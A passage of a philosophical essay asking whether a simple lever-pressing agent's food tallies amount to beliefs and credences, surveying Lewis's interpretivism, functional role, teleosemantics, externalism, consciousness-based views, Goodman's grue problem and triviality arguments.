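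A more serious difficulty is that the best interpretation may not be unique, since an agent's choices alone don't single out one set of credences. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, accepts that where the best interpretations conflict, the agent's attitudes are indeterminate. One option is to attribute to the agent only what those interpretations agree on. Suppose one gives the lever agent credences of 0.591 that a left press will bring food and 0.286 that a right press will, while another gives it 0.433 and 0.133. Both imply that the agent thinks food is more likely from the left lever. But they disagree about whether it thinks a left press is more likely than not to bring food, so there would be no fact about that.

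There may be fewer ties than this suggests. Elliott's *Radical Misinterpretation* (2023) stresses that Lewis's mature theory also takes account of what an agent would do after receiving different evidence, even if that evidence never arrives. Suppose the left lever stopped giving rewards and the agent kept pressing only that lever. If the agent started from 0.591 for the left lever and 0.286 for the right, with pseudo-counts of 1 and 1, it would come to prefer the right lever after 24 failures. If it started from 0.433 and 0.133, with pseudo-counts of 1 and 9, it would take 68. The two schemes therefore fit different agents, even though both fit the presses so far.

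These switching points still wouldn't exclude a scheme that squared every estimate, because squaring doesn't change their order. To exclude it, we have to appeal to the principle of charity and argue that 12 successes in 20 are poor evidence for a credence of 0.36.

### Functional role

Lewis thought that beliefs are inner states that cause behaviour, and that we identify them by their typical causes and effects. On this functional-role theory, an interpreter plays no part in fixing what an agent believes. According to Elliott, many readers have instead taken Lewis to mean that beliefs are nothing more than patterns of behaviour.

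The lever agent's counts have the role of a forecast, which combines with a desire for food to produce a press. Another agent might store the share of failures instead, 0.4 for left and 0.8 for right, and usually press the lever with the lower number. Its state has the same role, so its credences in food are 0.6 and 0.2, although it stores neither number.

Elliott compares subjective probabilities with temperature. We use numbers to track which things are hotter than others, but the temperature of a cup of tea doesn't represent a number. Likewise, 0.6 is our label for a state's place in a network of causes and effects. The label has to match what the state does, but the agent needn't contain anything that looks like the label.

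How precisely the role fixes the degree depends on how much the agent does with its estimates. The lever agent only compares them, so for such simple agents it may be safer to start with comparisons such as "food is likelier on the left" than with exact figures. Konek examines several ways of building credences from comparative beliefs, including a new account he calls epistemic interpretivism.

The unread tally looks like an easy case, because it has no effects and so no role. Tonneau discusses the philosopher William Ramsey's (not Frank Ramsey's) question of what properties a thing needs to be a representation at all. A count that changes with the food supply and does nothing else is a good candidate for something that carries information without representing anything.

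Lewis's postscript complicates this answer. He describes a mass-produced calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C, in which a certain hardware state normally stores the number 6099241494 in register 17. In one defective calculator, the state doesn't have its usual effects. Lewis says that this calculator still has the number in register 17, because the state stores that number in calculators of its kind. Similarly, if a broken wire prevents the third agent from reading its tally, but other agents of its kind read theirs, the tally still records 12 portions. If no agent of the kind has ever read such a tally, it has no content. One might object that what an agent believes shouldn't depend on how other agents work. Lewis is sympathetic to this objection, and describes his view as a compromise.

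The duplicate is a bigger problem for functional role. Everything inside it works as it does in the lever agent, so the role inside the agent can't make one tally about food and the other about wax. It can't even make either tally about pellets, since a count of anything else that arrived at the same moments would interact with the rest of the agent in the same way. The role could be extended to include causes in the world, but then the agent's surroundings would help fix the content. Lewis himself suggests that a state typically caused by round things is a good candidate for an experience of something round. By the same reasoning, a count that food typically raises is a good candidate for a count of food.

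### Teleosemantics

A heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping blood. Teleosemantics uses functions of this kind to explain how a state can have content and still be wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, proponents of teleosemantics usually take an item's function to be what natural selection, or some similar process, selected it for. In *Mental representation, naturalism, and teleosemantics*, Peter Godfrey-Smith traces the approach to books that Ruth Millikan and David Papineau published in the mid-1980s.

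In Millikan's version, a representation's content depends on whatever uses it. A frog snaps at a small dark object, and the snap feeds the frog only if the object is a fly. The visual state that triggers the snap therefore represents a fly, and a frog that snaps at a speck of dust has misrepresented the dust as a fly. Fred Dretske's version gives learning a larger role. An internal state can come to control a movement because of what it indicates, and it then has the function of indicating that thing.

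For the lever agent, the user of the tally is the process that picks a lever, and the function of that process is presumably to get food. The tally's function has to come from other levers the agent met earlier, or from its ancestors' lives, where the lever with the better record really was the better one. It can't come from the agent's own box, because both levers there give food half the time, so the agent would get as much food on average if it ignored the tally.

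The duplicate's history therefore matters. If its ancestors ate food, its tally is also about food, and all 12 of its recorded successes on the left are mistakes. The result is less clear if learning fixes the content. The taste of the pellets reinforces a press, and food and wax taste the same, so both agents might have a tally of pellets with that taste.

Shea combines functions with other relations between an agent and its world. On his account, a representation correlates with something relevant or has a matching structure, and so helps to explain how a system reliably achieves an outcome that evolution, learning or the system's own survival has stabilised. This helps with a familiar objection to relying on history. An agent that came together by pure chance, with 12, 8, 1 and 4 already in its store, would have no ancestors and no past learning, so on Millikan's theory its counts would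 have no content, however well it chose. Shea's account allows such an agent to acquire functions during its own lifetime by learning and surviving. However, Shea sets beliefs and desires aside, so even a successful account of this kind might show that the tally represents food without showing that the agent believes anything.

Degrees of belief are harder to account for. Tang argues in *Intentionality and Partial Belief* that Millikan's theory works for all-or-nothing beliefs but not for credences. Suppose a creature has a credence of 0.7 that there is food on its right and 0.3 that the food is on its left instead, where it would be three times as nourishing. Going left has the higher expected value (0.9 against 0.7), so the creature goes left and eats only if there is no food on the right. If its credence in food on the right were 0.8, it would go right (0.8 against 0.6) and eat only if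 there was food on the right. Whether the truth of "there is food on the right" helps the creature to eat therefore depends on the strength of the credence, so we can't work out the credence's content from the conditions under which the creature succeeds.

Tang rejects the alternative proposal that a credence of 0.7 works properly when the objective probability is 0.7, arguing that such a match is neither necessary nor sufficient. A creature with a credence of 0.7 can go right and eat when the probability is 0.75, and one whose credence matches exactly can gamble on the left and go hungry. A mismatch needn't be a malfunction either. Someone who knows only that a coin has either two heads or two tails should have a credence of 0.5 in heads, although the chance is 0 or 1. The lever agent's 0.6 is similar, since nothing in the agent went wrong.

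Another suggestion is that a credence of 0.6 is about whatever turns out true in 60% of the normal cases in which the agent is in that state. Tang objects that if a coin has two heads, it will land heads every time someone has a credence of 0.5 that it will. A defender could widen the class of cases to include other coins of unknown type, half of them with two tails, but the degree of credence would then depend on the class chosen. Among levers whose chances of delivering food are spread evenly from 0 to 1, those with 12 successes in 20 presses deliver food on the next press 59% of the time. Among copies of the lever agent's box, levers with the same record do so 50% of the time. The suggestion also doesn't settle what the credence is about, because when a lever delivers food half the time, "food" and "no food" are each true in half the cases.

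Teleosemantics can avoid much of this by explaining the counts and leaving the probabilities to another theory. Tang also discusses a related theory from Robert Stalnaker, who compares beliefs with tree rings. Ten rings indicate that a tree is ten years old because, when conditions are right, the tree has ten rings only if it is ten years old, and it has them because it is that old. Likewise, when the agent's counter works, it reads 12 only if 12 left presses have brought food, and it reads 12 because they have. So the tally can be an all-or-nothing record of the past, and the way the agent uses it can determine how strongly the agent expects the next press to bring food.

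Tang objects to two-step accounts like this one because a creature could have many credences and almost no all-or-nothing beliefs. We therefore need a theory that explains credences directly, and that theory would make the first step redundant. Tang cites Lewis's theory and the representation theorems as examples. But on Lewis's theory, the lever agent and the duplicate have the same narrow beliefs, so anyone who thinks one tally is about food and the other about wax still needs something like the first step.

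### Externalism

In 1975, Hilary Putnam imagined a distant planet where the clear liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but is a different substance from H₂O. The inhabitants call it "water", but their word refers to that other substance, even if a speaker there is internally just like one on Earth. Tyler Burge extended the point to beliefs in 1979, using the example of a man who thinks he has arthritis in his thigh. In a community where doctors used "arthritis" for thigh complaints too, the same man with the same sensations would have a different belief, and it could be true.

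Burge's example relies on a shared language, which the lever agent doesn't have, but Putnam's is easy to apply to the agent. Food has always caused the agent's successes and wax has always caused the duplicate's, so the agent's tally is about food and the duplicate's is about wax. Both tallies are accurate under externalism, though the duplicate's can have 12 errors under teleosemantics.

Suppose we now move the duplicate into a box with real food, and six of its next ten left presses bring some. Its store then holds 18 successes in 30 presses. If its category is still about wax, the last six successes were recorded in error. If the category has come to be about food, the first 12 were. If it was always about anything that looks and tastes this way, there are no errors. The duplicate's next press would be the same in each case.

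This is the main objection to externalism as an account of what moves an agent. Lewis wants to describe the beliefs that are "in the head" and govern behaviour. His example is Pierre, who has heard of a pretty city called Londres and believes that London is pretty. If Pierre had been psychologically the same but had heard of Bristol instead, he would have believed that Bristol was pretty. For Lewis, the difference lies outside Pierre's psychology, so a psychological interpretation should assign him the same beliefs in both cases. The lever agent and the duplicate would also share beliefs in this narrow sense, and those beliefs would be about pellets that look and taste like these.

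Stalnaker, in *Lewis on Intentionality*, questions whether we need narrow content, and argues that Lewis's account doesn't supply a version that could do what is expected of it. Externalists can also point out that we want to explain more than movements. We may want to know why the lever agent's presses nourish it and the duplicate's don't, and the difference between food and wax fully explains that. Shea similarly holds that content connects an agent's inner states with the distant features of its surroundings that it reacts to and acts on.

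Neither argument helps explain the degree of belief. Replacing food with wax changes what the 0.6 is about but not its value. Externalism alone also can't establish whether the unread tally has any content. Food causes that tally to rise, but it also causes crumbs to build up on the floor of the box, and the crumbs aren't a belief about how often the lever delivers food.

### Does content require consciousness?

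A shopping list is about milk because somebody uses it to think about milk. John Searle calls this kind of content derived, and holds that only minds have original content, which doesn't depend on anyone else's use of it. In his view, an unconscious state can have original content only if it could in principle become conscious. On this view, if the lever agent has no experiences, its tally is like the card with four numbers on it, and is about food only because the modeller takes it to be.

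According to Ball, other philosophers, including Terence Horgan and John Tienson, hold that what an experience is like fixes a narrow content from the inside, and that causal connections can then add a wider one. If the lever agent and the duplicate are conscious and their pellets taste the same, they share the narrow content and differ only in the wider content. The unread tally doesn't affect anything the agent experiences, so on this view it has no content of its own.

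These views explain why some people find it natural to say that a dog expects food but odd to say that a spam filter expects anything. They are less convincing about degrees of confidence. Frank Ramsey pointed out that the beliefs we hold most strongly often come with practically no feeling at all. Even if confidence did have a feel, it is hard to believe that 0.591 would feel different from 0.6. A defender could say that experience fixes what the agent is thinking about and that its dispositions fix how confident it is, but then degree would depend on functional role.

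The larger objection is that psychologists explain a great deal by attributing content to unconscious states. Shea's example is walking along a street, where people track the path and the movements of others and adjust their steps without attending to any of it. Searle can reply that some of these states could become conscious, and that the rest only have "as if" content. That reply is consistent, but much psychological explanation would then rely on "as if" content. The modeller could still use such content to predict when the lever agent will switch levers and to explain why it recovers from a run of bad luck, but she could not justifiably call the 0.6 the agent's own belief.

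### Whose categories?

All the frequencies so far depend on sorting results into food and no food. Nelson Goodman showed in 1955 that the same observations can support different predictions, depending on how we sort them. He defined "grue" so that it applies to things examined before a certain time if they are green, and to other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined before that time has been both green and grue. We therefore expect the first emerald examined after it to be green if we project "green", but blue if we project "grue".

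The same trick works on a tally. Suppose food came on eight of the agent's first ten left presses and on four of the next ten. Call a result "foothing" if it is food up to some fixed press and nothing after it. The sorting determines what the agent should expect from its 21st left press:

| Sorting | Count in 20 presses | Probability of food next |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 12 | 0.6 |
| Foothing, changing over after the 10th press | 14 (8 with food, 6 with nothing) | 0.3 |
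| Foothing, changing over after the 20th press | 12 | 0.4 |

Each count is correct. In the second row, foothing has a frequency of 0.7, but from the 11th press on, it means no food. The third row has the same count as the first but leads to a different forecast.

The definition of "foothing" mentions a particular press, but a definition of food can too. If we call the opposite results "nood" (nothing at first, food later), we can define food as foothing up to the changeover and nood after it. Whichever pair of words we start with, the other pair looks contrived, so mentioning a press doesn't show that "foothing" is artificial. Goodman's own solution was to prefer categories that people have successfully used for predictions in the past.

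For an agent with a working counter, part of the problem has a factual answer, because the modeller can check whether food on the 11th press raises the first count. If it does, the agent is counting food. If somebody crossed the wires of its sensor after the tenth press, so that getting nothing now raises the count, the agent is counting foothings. How the agent sorts outcomes therefore determines what its counts are counts of. A modeller who counts foothings when the agent counts food can describe the same 20 presses correctly, but not the agent's expectations.

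A changeover that hasn't happened yet is a harder case. If it is due after the 1,000th press, food and foothing have matched on every press so far and on every occasion when choosing well helped the agent to eat. Facts about past selection and learning therefore can't favour one over the other unless we add a preference for natural categories. Lewis adds one, counting "especially gruesome gerrymanders" as unsuitable contents for belief unless something else supports them. Elliott considers this preference less essential to Lewis's theory than many commentators do. The sensor's present wiring also helps somewhat, because it determines whether food would raise the count on the 1,001st press.

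Which way of sorting outcomes predicts well depends on how the lever behaves, not on what the agent or the modeller chooses. A "foothing" is food on one of the first ten presses or no food on a later press. If a lever gave food 80% of the time for the first ten presses and 20% of the time afterwards, it would produce foothings at a steady rate of 0.8. An agent that counted foothings would predict its outcomes better than one that counted food.

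### Could a stone have the same beliefs?

A stone outside warms in the sun while the agent makes its 25 presses. We can pair each of the stone's temperatures with the agent's tally at the same moment, so that its final temperature stands for 12, 8, 1 and 4. If such a mapping is enough to fix content, the stone also has a credence of 0.6 in food on the left. Putnam argued in 1988 that, by this kind of mapping, every ordinary physical system carries out every finite computation that takes no inputs, and Searle suggested that the wall behind him was running a word processor.

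Interpretivism faces a version of the same worry. Adrian Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, argues that on one reading, Lewis's two principles would add nothing to the physical facts, because anything Karl might do would trivially confirm them. If he walks into a wall, for example, we can always say that he wanted to.

The usual answer is that a mapping has to fit what would have happened as well as what did happen. If the agent's 25th press had turned out differently, its tally would have been different, but the stone would have been just as warm. The consistency condition already excludes the stone for this reason, except on interpretations in which food is uninformative. David Chalmers adds that the separate parts of a computation must correspond to separate parts of the system. The agent has four counts that can change independently, while the stone has only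 one temperature. The same answer helps Lewis, because his principles have to fit what Karl would do after any course of evidence. His principles also count against strange basic desires, such as a longing to walk into walls.

Causal structure rules out the stone, but it doesn't settle what a real counter is about, since one counter can support two consistent readings. History narrows the choice, because a counter that helped the agent's ancestors find food is more plausibly about food than about coins. History also counts against the stone, whose temperature never had a function.

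Jonathan Bennett proposes another restriction in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. He thinks we should explain behaviour by beliefs and desires only when they unify cases that no single mechanical explanation covers. An animal may look for food in many ways, prompted by many sights and smells. The chemical processes involved may have nothing in common, but in each case the animal does what it thinks will bring food. A thermostat fails this test because one simple mechanism explains everything it does.

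The lever agent is much like the thermostat. Two divisions and a comparison explain nearly all its presses, so under Bennett's standard we gain little by saying it believes anything. An agent that also followed smells, shook the hopper and waited by the door at feeding time would meet the standard much more easily, even if it kept the same tally.
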